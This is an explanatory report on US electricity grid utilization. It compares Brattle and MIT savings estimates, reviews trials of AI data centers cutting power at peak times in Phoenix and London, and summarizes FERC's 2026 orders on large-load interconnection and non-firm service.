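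An earlier Brattle study, from 2021, gave a higher national estimate for GETs, $5 billion a year. It started from a model of Kansas and Oklahoma, where spending about $90 million on the technologies would save about $175 million a year, Greentech Media reported. Both states have a lot of wind power and too few lines to export it, so GETs should do especially well there. Applying their results to the whole country probably overstates the savings.

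### What $1.34 billion means for a household

This rough conversion shows the scale of the savings and is not a result of the MIT study. Based on Berkeley Lab's figures, the United States used about 4,100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Spread over that amount, $1.34 billion is about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.2 percent of the average household price. A household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly the US average, would save about $3.40 a year, or about 6 cents in the $25 million case.

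Those amounts would be smaller in 2035 if electricity use grows as expected. They also exclude the savings for shops, offices and factories. If businesses passed all their savings on to consumers, the total would be about $10 per household. Even the 2021 estimate of $5 billion would take only about $13 a year off the household's own bill.

GETs can still be a good investment at these estimated savings, because the equipment is cheap and saves far more on some lines than on others. But the average national saving is too small to offset much of the recent rise in prices. In PJM, data centers added about one cent per kilowatt-hour through the capacity market alone, about 30 times the maximum saving in the MIT estimate.

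### The utility in the Brattle study

In March 2026, Hledik, Lam and Peters published *The Untapped Grid*, a Brattle study of how adding customers with less new construction could lower electricity rates. GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on clean power, and the Utilize Coalition, an industry group, commissioned it. The coalition's founding members include Google, Tesla, Carrier, Sparkfund and SPAN, according to Particle.news' *Google, Tesla and Allies Unveil 'Utilize' Coalition to Cut Power Costs*. Several members sell the batteries, electrical panels or heating and cooling controls that the study recommends, and coalition members reviewed a draft, but the study lists its assumptions in detail, so readers can check them.

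Hledik and colleagues imagined a mid-sized utility with a peak demand of 3,000 megawatts and an average rate of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. They defined utilization as average sales divided by installed generating capacity, which comes to 43 percent for this utility. The utility then gains 1,000 megawatts of new demand, half from large customers such as data centers, which connect to the high-voltage grid, and half from sources such as electric cars and heat pumps.

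In the status quo case, the utility builds plants and wires for all of it. New capacity costs 30 percent more than the average cost of the utility's existing capacity, but new customers pay rates based on that average. The utility covers the shortfall by raising everyone's rates.

In the other case, half of the large customers' demand needs no new infrastructure because those customers cut their use at peak times or generate their own power. The utility also assembles 500 megawatts of distributed resources, such as home batteries, smart thermostats, controlled car charging and efficiency improvements. Hledik and colleagues assumed that each megawatt of these resources would replace 0.9 megawatts of generating capacity, 0.25 of transmission and 0.4 of distribution. The table shows the effect on what the utility has to build, leaving out reserves and a small amount of existing spare capacity.

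| Megawatts | Generation | Transmission | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New peak demand | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Large customers' flexibility or own power | −250 | −250 | 0 |
| Distributed resources | −450 | −125 | −200 |
| Still to build | 300 | 625 | 300 |

Most of the transmission still has to be built, because much of the spending on high-voltage lines does not depend on peak demand. The largest reduction is in power plants, which utilities are also struggling to get quickly.

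| Result | No new demand | Status quo | Fuller use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Average rate per kilowatt-hour | 14.0 cents | 14.2 cents | 13.5 cents |
| Utility's annual earnings | $317 million | $435 million | $390 million |
| Time to connect new demand | Not applicable | 5 to 10 years | 1 to 5 years |

Rates rise 1.4 percent in the status quo case and fall 3.4 percent with fuller use. The utility earns a higher return on its shareholders' money with fuller use, partly because under the study's assumptions it keeps a tenth of the net savings from distributed resources. But its total earnings are $45 million a year lower than if it builds everything. Latitude Media quotes Hledik as calling for "new regulatory models" that reward utilities for paying customers to use less power.

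The study lists GETs among the ways to raise utilization and mentions PPL's capacity gains, but its calculation does not account for GETs separately. All the avoided construction in the table comes from flexible large customers and distributed resources. The result therefore supports the Columbia paper's argument about demand response much more than its argument about GETs.

### From one utility to $110 billion

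To estimate national savings, Hledik and colleagues assumed that US electricity sales would grow by 20 to 30 percent between 2025 and 2030. They scaled up the 3.4 percent rate reduction to get savings of $11 billion to $17 billion a year by 2030, then multiplied this by ten for a total of $110 billion to $170 billion over a decade.

The multiplication uses the 2030 level of savings for every year. If savings instead grew steadily from 2026 to 2030 and then stayed level through 2035, the ten-year total would be about $90 billion to $135 billion. The figures are in nominal dollars, so they include future inflation.

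The result also depends on the cost of the distributed resources, which the study assumes is $50 a year per kilowatt, or $25 million a year for the whole portfolio. Hledik and colleagues say the figure can be this low because technology companies or the customers who own the devices may pay part of the cost. Rates still fell when they doubled it to $100. The extra $25 million is about 0.14 cents per kilowatt-hour of the utility's sales, which would cut the saving from 3.4 percent to roughly 2.4 percent.

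They tested six other changes, including half as many distributed resources and no spare capacity at the start, and rates fell in every case. In the most favorable case, the utility served all the new demand without building anything, and rates fell 11 percent. But each test changed only one assumption, so none covers a utility that has expensive batteries, few volunteers and no spare capacity at the same time.

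Hledik and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and recommend separate analysis for each state or utility. They acknowledge several limits:

- They left out other causes of rate changes, such as gas prices and the replacement of old equipment.
- All the new demand arrives in the same year as the measures to serve it.
- New customers pay average-cost rates, although regulators could charge data centers more and so prevent the 1.4 percent increase without any change in utilization.

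They also warn that in regions such as PJM, capacity prices may stay high if demand grows much faster than supply. Utility Dive described the national total as savings for customers of vertically integrated utilities, which own both power plants and wires. The study applies that total to all US consumers, though savings on generation are less certain where utilities buy capacity in an auction.

### Why the totals are not comparable

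Dividing Brattle's $11 billion to $17 billion by current electricity use gives about 0.3 to 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $28 to $44 a year for the same household. This is roughly ten times the MIT maximum, but it does not mean that flexible demand is ten times as valuable as GETs.

The MIT figure is the reduction in what the country would spend to build and run a power system that supplies the same electricity. Much of the Brattle figure is a shift in who pays. In the earlier example of a utility with room for a data center, existing customers saved $100 million a year because the data center paid that share of the utility's fixed costs, which stayed at $600 million. That money benefits existing customers, but it would not appear as a saving in GenX.

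The two estimates also use different baselines. Knittel and colleagues compared the 2035 system with and without GETs. Hledik and colleagues based their national figure on the 3.4 percent fall from today's rate, so it includes the benefit of adding new customers. The saving would be 4.8 percent of today's rate if measured against the status quo case, in which the same customers arrive and the utility builds for all of them.

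The two totals also cannot be added together. A battery near a city and a higher limit on the power line into that city may both remove the need for the same power plant, but customers can avoid paying for that plant only once.

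## Data centers that cut power at peak times: the Phoenix trial

Part of the saving in the Brattle study comes from data centers and other large customers using less grid power at peak times. In May 2025, engineers in Phoenix, Arizona, tested whether an AI data center could do this and still do its work acceptably. They cut power by a quarter for three hours on 256 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

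### How a data center can use less grid power

The operator can postpone some of the work. Training an AI model often takes days or weeks, and the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current state. The operator can stop a job at a checkpoint, leave the chips idle through the peak and resume from there afterward.

Another option is to slow the chips. The power a chip uses for computing depends roughly on its voltage and clock speed:

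Power ≈ constant × voltage² × clock speed

A slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, so its power falls faster than its speed. If voltage and speed both drop by 10 percent, power falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent of its earlier level. The real saving is smaller because a chip uses some power whatever its speed.

An operator with several sites can send work to one where the grid is under less strain, if that site has spare chips and users can accept a slightly longer wait. Batteries or generators can also power the building while the computers run as usual. Evolved Energy Research's *From Firm Load to Flexible Resource* points out that all these measures have costs, which fall on data center operators, utilities or their customers. Batteries also have to recharge, and most backup generators burn diesel.

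Some tasks cannot wait, such as answering a chatbot user within seconds or keeping a video stream up with the viewer. Large operators expect 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Even operators of the lowest-grade data centers wanted power more than 99 percent of the time, according to *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid* (Plautz, 2025). While running these tasks, a data center can cut its grid power by switching to batteries or generators, but not by pausing or slowing its chips.

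### What happened in Phoenix

The GPUs were in a commercial data center run by Oracle. Emerald AI, a startup, supplied the software that controlled them. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, and the journal *Nature Energy* published the study in 2026.

Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, helped set the targets. The cluster had to cut its power use over 15 minutes to 25 percent below its average and hold it there for three hours. It then had to return to normal over 15 minutes without exceeding its earlier level, because a rebound could create a second peak. The cluster met these requirements on May 1, during Arizona Public Service's peak, and again on May 3, during Salt River Project's.

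The researchers gave each computing job a label that set how much it could slow down, on average, over three to six hours:

| Class | Largest slowdown allowed | Jobs in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Inference (answering requests) |
| Flex 1 | 10% | Inference |
| Flex 2 | 25% | Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), inference |
| Flex 3 | 50% | Training, fine-tuning, inference |

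The software took the whole reduction from jobs other than Flex 0. On May 1, it paused some jobs and took GPUs away from others, without limiting the power of individual chips. On May 3, it slowed chips and paused jobs. The team also replayed a California emergency from August 2020, in which the cluster cut its power use by 15 percent and then by another 10. In all, Colangelo and colleagues ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and every job stayed within its limit.

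In the trial, slowing all the flexible jobs a little gave the highest average output, while pausing the most flexible ones first disturbed the fewest jobs. Moderate power limits hurt the training of new models more than they hurt fine-tuning or inference.

How much power a cluster can cut depends heavily on its mix of work. In one of the four mixes, 14 of the 32 servers ran jobs that could not slow at all, 14 ran jobs that could lose half their output, and 4 ran jobs that could lose a quarter. The cluster as a whole could therefore lose 25 percent of its output. Slowing chips reduces power by a larger percentage than output, so the cluster could cut power by 25 percent without reaching that limit. A cluster that mostly answered chatbot users could have cut much less.

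The trial was easier than normal operation in several ways. The researchers designed the job mixes with Databricks, an AI software company, and no customer was waiting for the results. Before the tests began, they measured how each job responded to power limits. They also counted only the power used by the GPUs, not by cooling, networking and the rest of the building. If GPUs use 60 percent of a site's power and nothing else changes, a 25 percent cut in GPU power reduces the site's total by only 15 percent.

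The cluster was also tiny. Its 256 GPUs typically draw up to 400 watts each, or about 100 kilowatts in total. A quarter of that is roughly what seven central air conditioners use.

Ten of the study's 15 authors worked for Emerald AI, which sells the software. One worked for NVIDIA, which made the chips and would sell more of them if data centers could connect to the grid sooner. Emerald AI's chief executive told the podcast Cleaning Up (2026) that NVIDIA and National Grid have both invested in his company. The other four authors came from Salt River Project and EPRI. The utilities helped set the targets, which makes the result more credible because they know what kind of reduction is useful. However, nobody without a stake in the outcome has repeated the test.

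### Where "10 to 40 percent" may come from

Millican and colleagues write that the Arizona project achieved 10 to 40 percent "flexibility in workload" during a simulated peak, but the Phoenix study reports a 25 percent cut in power at both utilities' peaks. Workload and power are also different quantities, because a slowed chip can use 25 percent less power while losing less than 25 percent of its output.

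A later trial in London had the same range, with a cluster cutting its power by 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. But that trial took place in December 2025, after the June article that the Columbia paper cites for Arizona. Some of the other Phoenix experiments may have covered the wider range, or the article may have described what the partners hoped to achieve. The best-documented figure for Phoenix is a 25 percent cut in GPU power for three hours.

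### London, Virginia and the other pilots

The London trial was a harder test of the software. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) report running 96 newer NVIDIA chips for five days at a site owned by Nebius, a cloud computing company. The cluster drew 130 kilowatts. National Grid and EPRI sent it 22 requests to change its power use, some without warning, and the software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish.

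In a replay of a 2019 British emergency, the cluster cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds. In another test, it cut 40 percent in about a minute. It also reduced its power in a replay of the demand surge during a televised football match, when viewers across Britain switch on their kettles at the break. Williams and colleagues report that the cluster met every one of its more than 200 power targets and that high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed.

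They describe the conditions as normal production, but EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* says the operator took the cluster out of active production for the test. The jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch inference, which handles requests in bulk with no user waiting. So the London trial, like the Phoenix one, showed that software can reduce the power used by jobs that can wait.

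A third trial dealt with work that can't be delayed. Williams and colleagues limited the power of 80 GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, for three hours. A testing program generated requests, and software sent about 10 percent of them to an identical cluster in Chicago. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first part of an answer grew by about 0.03 seconds, which few users would notice.

Moving work from Ashburn to Chicago could relieve full power lines in northern Virginia. But both sites are in PJM, and power use in Chicago rose as the work arrived. To reduce PJM's total peak by moving work, an operator would have to send it outside the region or to a site that used less power for the same job.

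EPRI's DCFlex program, which organized the trials, now has more than 65 members. Its first three pilots were in Phoenix, in Lenoir, North Carolina, and in Paris. In Lenoir, Google and Duke Energy tested flexible cloud computing. The Columbia paper says all three showed that data centers can cut or shift computing at peak hours. But Sweeney (2025), an EPRI engineer, lists the Paris pilot as a test of fault ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief grid disturbance. Fault ride-through matters for reliability because many data centers disconnecting at once could destabilize the grid, but it doesn't lower peak demand.

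In February 2026, EPRI added six more sites in the United States and Europe. Some of these test more than peak cuts. At a data center in Dallas, researchers compared the emissions of a 2-megawatt backup generator running on diesel and on hydrotreated vegetable oil, according to EPRI's *DCFlex Demonstrations*.

The largest planned test is at Aurora, a 96-megawatt data center in Virginia more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. NVIDIA, Emerald AI and the data center company Digital Realty planned to open it later in 2026, the World Economic Forum (2026) reported. EPRI scheduled its test there for late in the year. PJM is taking part, which Emerald AI's chief executive told S&P Global (2025) was to make sure the site's behavior meets the grid's needs. Aurora should give the first good evidence of whether cooling and other building systems also use less power when thousands of chips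 cut theirs together.

Conventional computing has had one larger test, which did not use GPUs. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* describes a 70-megawatt data center testbed where the company Verrus, working with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, demonstrated rapid power cuts and switching to on-site supply.

### What a 25-megawatt cut is worth

Suppose a data center in PJM draws 100 megawatts around the clock and can cut 25 megawatts whenever the grid nears its peak. PJM's latest auction, for the year from June 2028, set a capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a requirement of 0.9401 megawatts of capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. (The ratio is below one because PJM has already discounted each plant's capacity for likely outages.) The saving is therefore:

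25 × 0.9401 × $325 × 365 = about $2.8 million a year

That is a quarter of the data center's capacity cost, or 0.3 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses.

If PJM counted on the cut when it forecast the peak, it would buy 23.5 megawatts less capacity. Otherwise it would buy the same amount, and everyone else would pay the $2.8 million that the data center avoided.

For now, lower demand is unlikely to reduce the price that all customers pay, though it could in a normal auction. PJM's auction ended 6,831 megawatts short of its target, with the price at the cap. New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement* reports that the price would have been $554.72 without the cap. Many data centers would have to cut their peaks before the price fell below $325. Until then, the main benefit to other customers would be a lower risk of blackouts.

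A lower peak can also save the cost of a new power line. If the lines into a town can carry 400 megawatts and the town's demand peaks at 320, a new 100-megawatt data center would raise the peak to 420, and the utility would need another line. If the data center cut its demand by 25 megawatts at that peak, the total would be 395, which the existing lines could carry. The cut has to come when the town's lines are full, which may not be when PJM's total demand is highest.

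For the data center, $2.8 million is a modest reward. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, and the operator can rent the chip out for $2 an hour, each megawatt-hour of computing brings in $2,000 in sales. Cutting 25 megawatts for 50 hours a year would put $2.5 million of sales at risk, nearly as much as the capacity saving, though the operator would lose less if it could do the work later.

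An earlier grid connection is worth far more. At the same price, opening a 100-megawatt data center a year sooner would bring in up to $1.75 billion in sales, before subtracting the considerable cost of the chips. In E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster*, Tom Wilson of EPRI said technology companies are interested in flexibility because "it can get them connected months to years faster". This supports the suggestion from Columbia's roundtables to offer faster connections in return for flexibility.

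### The Duke estimate of 98 gigawatts

In the 2025 study *Rethinking Load Growth*, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the US grid could take if the new customers cut their use at the busiest times. They added a constant year-round load to past hourly demand in each large grid region, and cut that load whenever total demand would otherwise have exceeded the region's past peak.

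The study measures the cuts as a share of the energy that the new customers could use in a year. Press reports sometimes call this a share of time, which is different because most of the cuts are partial. The last two columns convert the energy into hours:

| Energy given up | New load the grid could take | Equal to a full shutdown for | Equal to a 25% cut for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 22 hours | 88 hours |
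| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 44 hours | 175 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 88 hours | 350 hours |

For comparison, Berkeley Lab's central case has the average draw of all US data centers growing by about 52 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030.

Colangelo and colleagues cite the Duke work to support their own, writing that cuts of roughly 25 percent for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 gigawatts. They have the amount of energy about right but the timing wrong. In the hour when existing customers reach their record demand, they use all the power the grid is assumed to supply, so the new load has to fall to zero rather than by 25 percent.

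In a hypothetical region with a limit of 1,000 megawatts, existing demand reaches that limit for one hour of the year and 950 megawatts for another 20 hours, and stays below 900 the rest of the time. A new 100-megawatt data center would have to cut 100 megawatts for one hour and 50 megawatts for 20 hours. That is a total of 1,100 megawatt-hours, or 0.13 percent of what it could use in a year. If it could cut only 25 megawatts, demand would exceed the limit by 75 megawatts in the first hour and by 25 in each of the other 20.

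So the Duke estimate requires much deeper cuts than the Phoenix software made. Batteries or generators could make up the difference, or the region could build some new capacity and need smaller cuts from the data center. Either way, the 98 gigawatts would cost more than installing software.

### Lines, heat waves and emissions

The Duke study compares demand with what each region as a whole has supplied before, and does not model the power lines inside it. A region can have plenty of spare generation while the substation nearest a proposed data center is full. Supporters can reply that a flexible data center can cut its power use when a line is full, not only at regional peaks, and that developers can choose better sites. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes a study that proposes changing how developers choose sites,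 so that they no longer pick one and then wait years to learn whether the grid can serve it. This would help future projects but do little for developers who have already bought land.

Long heat waves are another concern, because demand can peak every afternoon for a week or more. If output falls in step with power, a 25 percent cut for three hours a day removes at most 45 minutes of work a day. A ten-day heat wave would then delay a job by up to seven and a half hours, which is tolerable for training jobs. Batteries can usually recharge overnight.

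A winter storm may be worse, because demand can stay high day and night. A 25 percent cut lasting three days would delay training by 18 hours, and batteries would have little chance to recharge. The Duke researchers found that cuts would last about two hours on average, but grid planners have to prepare for the worst event. The longest cut in the London trial was ten hours.

Other customers also need the spare capacity. Their annual demand may grow by 926 terawatt-hours by 2030, an average of about 106 gigawatts. If that growth adds to the peaks and utilities don't build enough to keep pace, it will use up capacity that the Duke study treats as available to new customers with flexible demand.

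The effect on emissions depends on which power plants run when the computing moves. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that shifting much of data centers' power use away from peak hours might lower average energy costs, but that flexible operation raised emissions by up to 3 percent in two of the modeled regions, where coal and gas supply more of the power. The model minimizes cost, and the cheapest time to run a data center may be at night, when coal plants have power to spare.

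An operator can aim for lower emissions instead. In one London test, the cluster followed a signal that gave the carbon intensity of Britain's power every five minutes, and EPRI reports that it reduced emissions by more than 10 percent. But the hours with the dirtiest power are not always those with the highest demand, so a data center that follows a carbon signal may save less capacity. A data center that meets its obligations by running diesel generators would add to local air pollution, though only for a few dozen hours a year.

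### Contracts with Google and in Silicon Valley

Google says its agreements with US utilities cover 1 gigawatt of demand response. In August 2025, it announced two of these agreements, with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce or reschedule machine learning work when the grid is under strain. It had already spent several years moving non-urgent computing to hours and regions with cleaner power.

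Google has agreed to cut one gigawatt, which is far more than the kilowatts in the Phoenix and London trials but only about 1 percent of the load in the Duke estimate. This figure doesn't measure how much Google has cut during actual emergencies.

The World Economic Forum describes a different arrangement in Santa Clara, California, where the city utility, Silicon Valley Power, offers data centers more capacity than it could otherwise supply if they agree to be flexible. Emerald AI runs the program and is the source of the account, which does not give the number of megawatts or the penalty for failing to cut power.

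In March 2026, EPRI released Flex MOSAIC, a framework that describes a customer's flexibility by how much notice it needs, how much and how fast it can cut power, how long it can hold the cut, how often it can repeat it and when it is available. These details determine whether a utility can rely on an agreement with the customer. The framework sorts customers into five classes, so a utility could treat a data center that can cut 40 percent of its power in a minute differently from one that needs a day's notice. Planners could use the same terms in their forecasts.

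Long commitments may be harder to obtain than short trials. In Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*, Emerald AI's chief executive says the company's software takes weeks to install. But if a utility relies on a data center's flexibility instead of building a power plant or line that would have served customers for decades, the data center has to stay flexible for a long time too. Latitude Media's *A reality check on flexible data centers* questions whether the largest technology companies will agree to that, and notes that only a handful of US projects have experimented with flexibility so far.

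### Demand response by other customers

Factories, shops and households have been selling demand response for much longer than data centers, and they still provide most of it. PJM Interconnection reported that demand response made up 5 percent of the capacity it secured for 2028/29. But the amount offered fell from about 10,800 megawatts in the auction for 2018/19 to 7,700 in the latest one, even though the capacity price nearly doubled. Changes in PJM's rules make the comparison rough, but high capacity prices alone have not brought in more of these customers. Another way to reach them is dynamic pricing. Utilities in California have tested prices that change every hour with conditions on the grid, so a household can save money by charging its car at a cheaper time, and a farm can do the same with its irrigation pumping. Customers don't have to promise a particular reduction, which makes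 it easier to sign up, but planners then have to estimate from past behavior how far demand will fall on the hottest day.

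## The federal regulator's orders on data centers and grid technology

FERC issued its main orders on data centers on June 18, 2026, five days before the Columbia paper appeared. The orders cover several of the same subjects, including flexible connections, GETs and who pays for upgrades. The paper describes a national rule on large loads as still pending, but this was out of date by publication because FERC had already chosen to write to each region separately.

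### Six orders instead of one national rule

In October 2025, the Department of Energy told FERC to consider a national rule with one set of terms for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission system. FERC opened a proceeding and received hundreds of comments, then concluded that ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' comparison of the orders, *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections*. In its announcement, FERC gave another reason: the regions differ too much in market design and progress for one solution to suit them all.

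The six orders went to PJM, MISO, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and the grid operators of California, New York and New England. FERC preliminarily found that each operator's tariff, the prices and terms it files with FERC, might be unjust and unreasonable. The operators had 60 days to defend their tariffs or propose changes, and 30 days to report how they would ensure enough generation for large loads. They could also ask for up to 90 more days to write their own proposals, and all six did.

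The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had encouraged grid operators to propose tariff changes themselves. To impose a change, FERC has to show that the existing tariff is unjust and then decide what should replace it. If an operator proposes the change, FERC only has to find the proposal reasonable. This is quicker, but it leaves most of the drafting to the operators and their member utilities.

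FERC asked the operators to address five issues:

- **Studies.** An operator has to work out what new equipment a large load would need. FERC suggested a limit of 60 to 90 days for this, with nonrefundable fees to discourage speculative requests.
- **Cost shifting.** FERC wanted public data on the cost of upgrades for large loads, and agreements that make those customers responsible for it.
- **Co-location.** Most tariffs had no clear terms for a data center that shares a site with a power plant. FERC handled PJM's terms in a separate case.
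- **Flexible service.** Customers willing to limit their use of the grid should have a service that reflects it.
- **New generators for large loads.** A plant that only serves a data center next door, and matches its output to the data center's demand, puts less strain on the grid and may need a shorter study.

FERC suggested defining a large load as one of at least 50 megawatts that connects above 69 kilovolts. A 30-megawatt data center would have come under the Energy Department's rule but would fall outside this definition.

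FERC encouraged utilities outside the six regions to make similar changes but did not require them to, according to RMI, a clean-energy research group. These utilities serve much of the Southeast and West and include the two Arizona utilities that took part in the Phoenix trial. FERC has left open the possibility of a later rule for them.

### Who pays when a data center uses less than it asked for

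Suppose a developer requests 500 megawatts and the utility spends $100 million on the transmission upgrades. At ordinary transmission rates, 500 megawatts of service would bring in $80 million over the contract. But the developer builds only part of the project and uses 200 megawatts, so it pays $32 million. Other customers have to cover the remaining $68 million.

FERC wants a standard cost recovery agreement to prevent this. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes FERC's preliminary view that the minimum payment should depend on how many megawatts the customer requested. The customer would also have to post financial security. In the example, the developer would owe $80 million regardless of how much power it used.

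That still leaves $20 million, the kind of gap that probably worries consumer advocates. Advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not address how the region divides the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC wrote that large customers should bear "all costs" of their service, but whether they will depends on how each operator sets the minimum payment. A minimum based on megawatts and average rates would fall short wherever new equipment costs more than old.

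Many utilities already negotiate such agreements one by one, often with security covering ten years of expected costs. Commissioner Judy Chang cautioned that these individual deals may not be enough to protect other customers, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

Federal protection also applies only at the wholesale level. FERC stated in its fact sheet that it guards against cost shifting among transmission customers, which are mostly utilities, and leaves the protection of retail customers to the states. A utility could therefore pay the right amount for the lines that serve a data center and still spread that cost across all the households it supplies.

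### Non-firm service in PJM and the Southwest Power Pool

Berkeley Lab had classed non-firm service as a longer-term option because no procedures for it existed. One region now has them, and PJM's are well advanced.

FERC first ordered PJM to create new services in December 2025, for data centers that share a site with a power plant. It settled most of the terms in FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), which also came out on June 18. There are three services:

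- Interim service is non-firm and lasts until the utility finishes the upgrades the customer needs. The customer then moves automatically to normal firm service.
- Firm contract demand guarantees the customer power up to a fixed number of megawatts. It must not draw more than that from the grid.
- Non-firm contract demand also has a fixed number of megawatts, but PJM supplies them only when the system has room.

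PJM will curtail interim and non-firm customers before it calls on its pre-emergency demand response program, which pays factories and shops to use less power when asked. It can curtail them when lines are full or when generation or reserves are short. A customer with firm contract demand has the same protection as everyone else.

In return, interim and non-firm customers pay no charge for generation capacity. At the latest auction price, that would save a 100-megawatt data center about $11 million a year, far less than the value of opening earlier.

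Other customers can also gain. PJM does not have to include load with non-firm contract demand when it plans for generation, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. The Phoenix and London trials could not show that anyone would buy less capacity because of a data center's flexibility.

A data center can't easily tell how often PJM would cut it off. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, asked for details of when PJM would make cuts and which loads it would cut first. FERC decided that the tariff needs to give only the order of priority. PJM can put the triggers in its manuals and individual contracts, because operators need room to judge an emergency as it develops. That is sensible for reliability, but a lender deciding whether to finance a data center will want to know how many hours it could be cut off.

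PJM had also wanted customers with two kinds of service to use separate wires for each, but FERC found that PJM had not justified this. If a single connection can carry both, a 100-megawatt data center could take 75 megawatts as firm service and 25 as non-firm. It would then only have to cut its power use by up to a quarter, about as much as the Phoenix software managed. The firm part might still have to wait for upgrades.

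PJM's market monitor said that interim service makes the system more complicated to protect, so PJM can offer only a limited amount, and that someone will have to decide who gets it if too many data centers apply.

SPP's version is called Conditional High Impact Large Load Service. FERC approved it on June 5, 2026, according to Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*. It offers much the same bargain, in which data centers connect sooner and SPP can cut their service when the grid is strained, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*. The service took effect on July 1, and SPP was soon working on a minimum speed for cuts, according to the law blog Climate Solutions Law (2026).

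### Why FERC rejected mandatory cuts in PJM

PJM's interim service addresses a shortage of transmission, not generation. PJM had asked for the service to last until the region had enough generation for the new load, but FERC refused in its December 2025 order. A data center therefore becomes a firm customer as soon as its transmission upgrades are ready, even if PJM has failed to buy enough capacity, as it did in its last two auctions.

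In August 2026 PJM tried another way to close this gap. POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* describes the plan. The plan would have covered new loads of at least 50 megawatts that start up after June 1, 2027. A data center could avoid cuts by paying for new capacity equal to its demand. In a shortage, PJM could cut any part of the data center's demand that new capacity didn't cover, and would do so before turning to ordinary demand response.

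PJM also proposed to leave this uncovered demand out of its capacity auctions from 2029/30, so that the demand would not raise prices for other customers. Data centers whose power PJM cut would receive up to half the rate it charges power plants for failing to perform.

In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan. It found that the curtailment scheme intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

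The rejected August plan and the services approved in the June orders both put data centers first in line for power cuts. The decisions probably differed because a data center chooses non-firm transmission service, which FERC regulates, and gets an earlier connection in return. Under the August plan, a data center that had waited for its upgrades and paid for firm service could still have lost power because of its size and the date it opened. States traditionally decide which retail customers to cut in a shortage.

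For now, PJM can ask data centers to be flexible but cannot require it. Data centers that can wait for firm service may prefer it, and their demand will count in the capacity auctions like any other demand.

PJM's other response to the shortage was the backstop auction, in which demand response could compete with new power plants for contracts of up to 15 years. Contracts of that length would suit the long commitments that utilities want from data centers. In a rare filing at FERC, the Department of Energy urged PJM to protect other customers from the cost. Howland (2026) reported in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the department wanted PJM to track projects that developers delay, shrink or cancel, so that the customers responsible for new power plants pay for them.

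### What the operators proposed in November

All six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). The article is a weak source because Gayed writes an investor newsletter and uses the filings to recommend a stock, but it credits the details to the law firm Holland & Knight. The table lists the prices at which operators would cut non-firm loads, as Gayed reports them, and the supply outlook each operator gave FERC in July, as Climate Solutions Law summarized it.

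| Operator | Supply outlook in July 2026 | Power price that triggers cuts, per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Short of capacity at times | No set price |
| MISO | Adequate for now | $100 |
| SPP | Reserve margin of 17.1 percent in its eastern area | $25 |
| New York | Possible shortfall of over 1,800 MW from 2033 | $200 |
| New England | Healthy reserves, little growth so far | $250 |
| California | Surplus of more than 2.5 gigawatts | No set price |

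According to the grid operators, California and New England have the spare capacity that can allow a new data center to lower other customers' rates, but PJM does not.

Under the price trigger in New England's filing, the operator would cut all or part of a non-firm load when the local price went above $250, which now happens in about 1 percent of hours, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). Even a data center that shut down completely each time would give up no more energy than in the 1 percent case of the Duke study. But high prices in New England often come during winter cold spells, so many of those hours could fall within a few days.

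The trigger also protects other customers from some of the effect on energy prices. A data center that earns $2,000 from each megawatt-hour of computing would pay $300 for the power and help push the price up further, but it can't do so if it has to stop buying at $250.

SPP's $25 is much harder to interpret. Energy in PJM averaged $75 in the first seven months of 2026. Power is usually cheaper in SPP's windy region, but its price must often be above $25. Few data centers could run on those terms. The figure may belong to a separate service that SPP was developing for loads that respond to prices, such as cryptocurrency mining.

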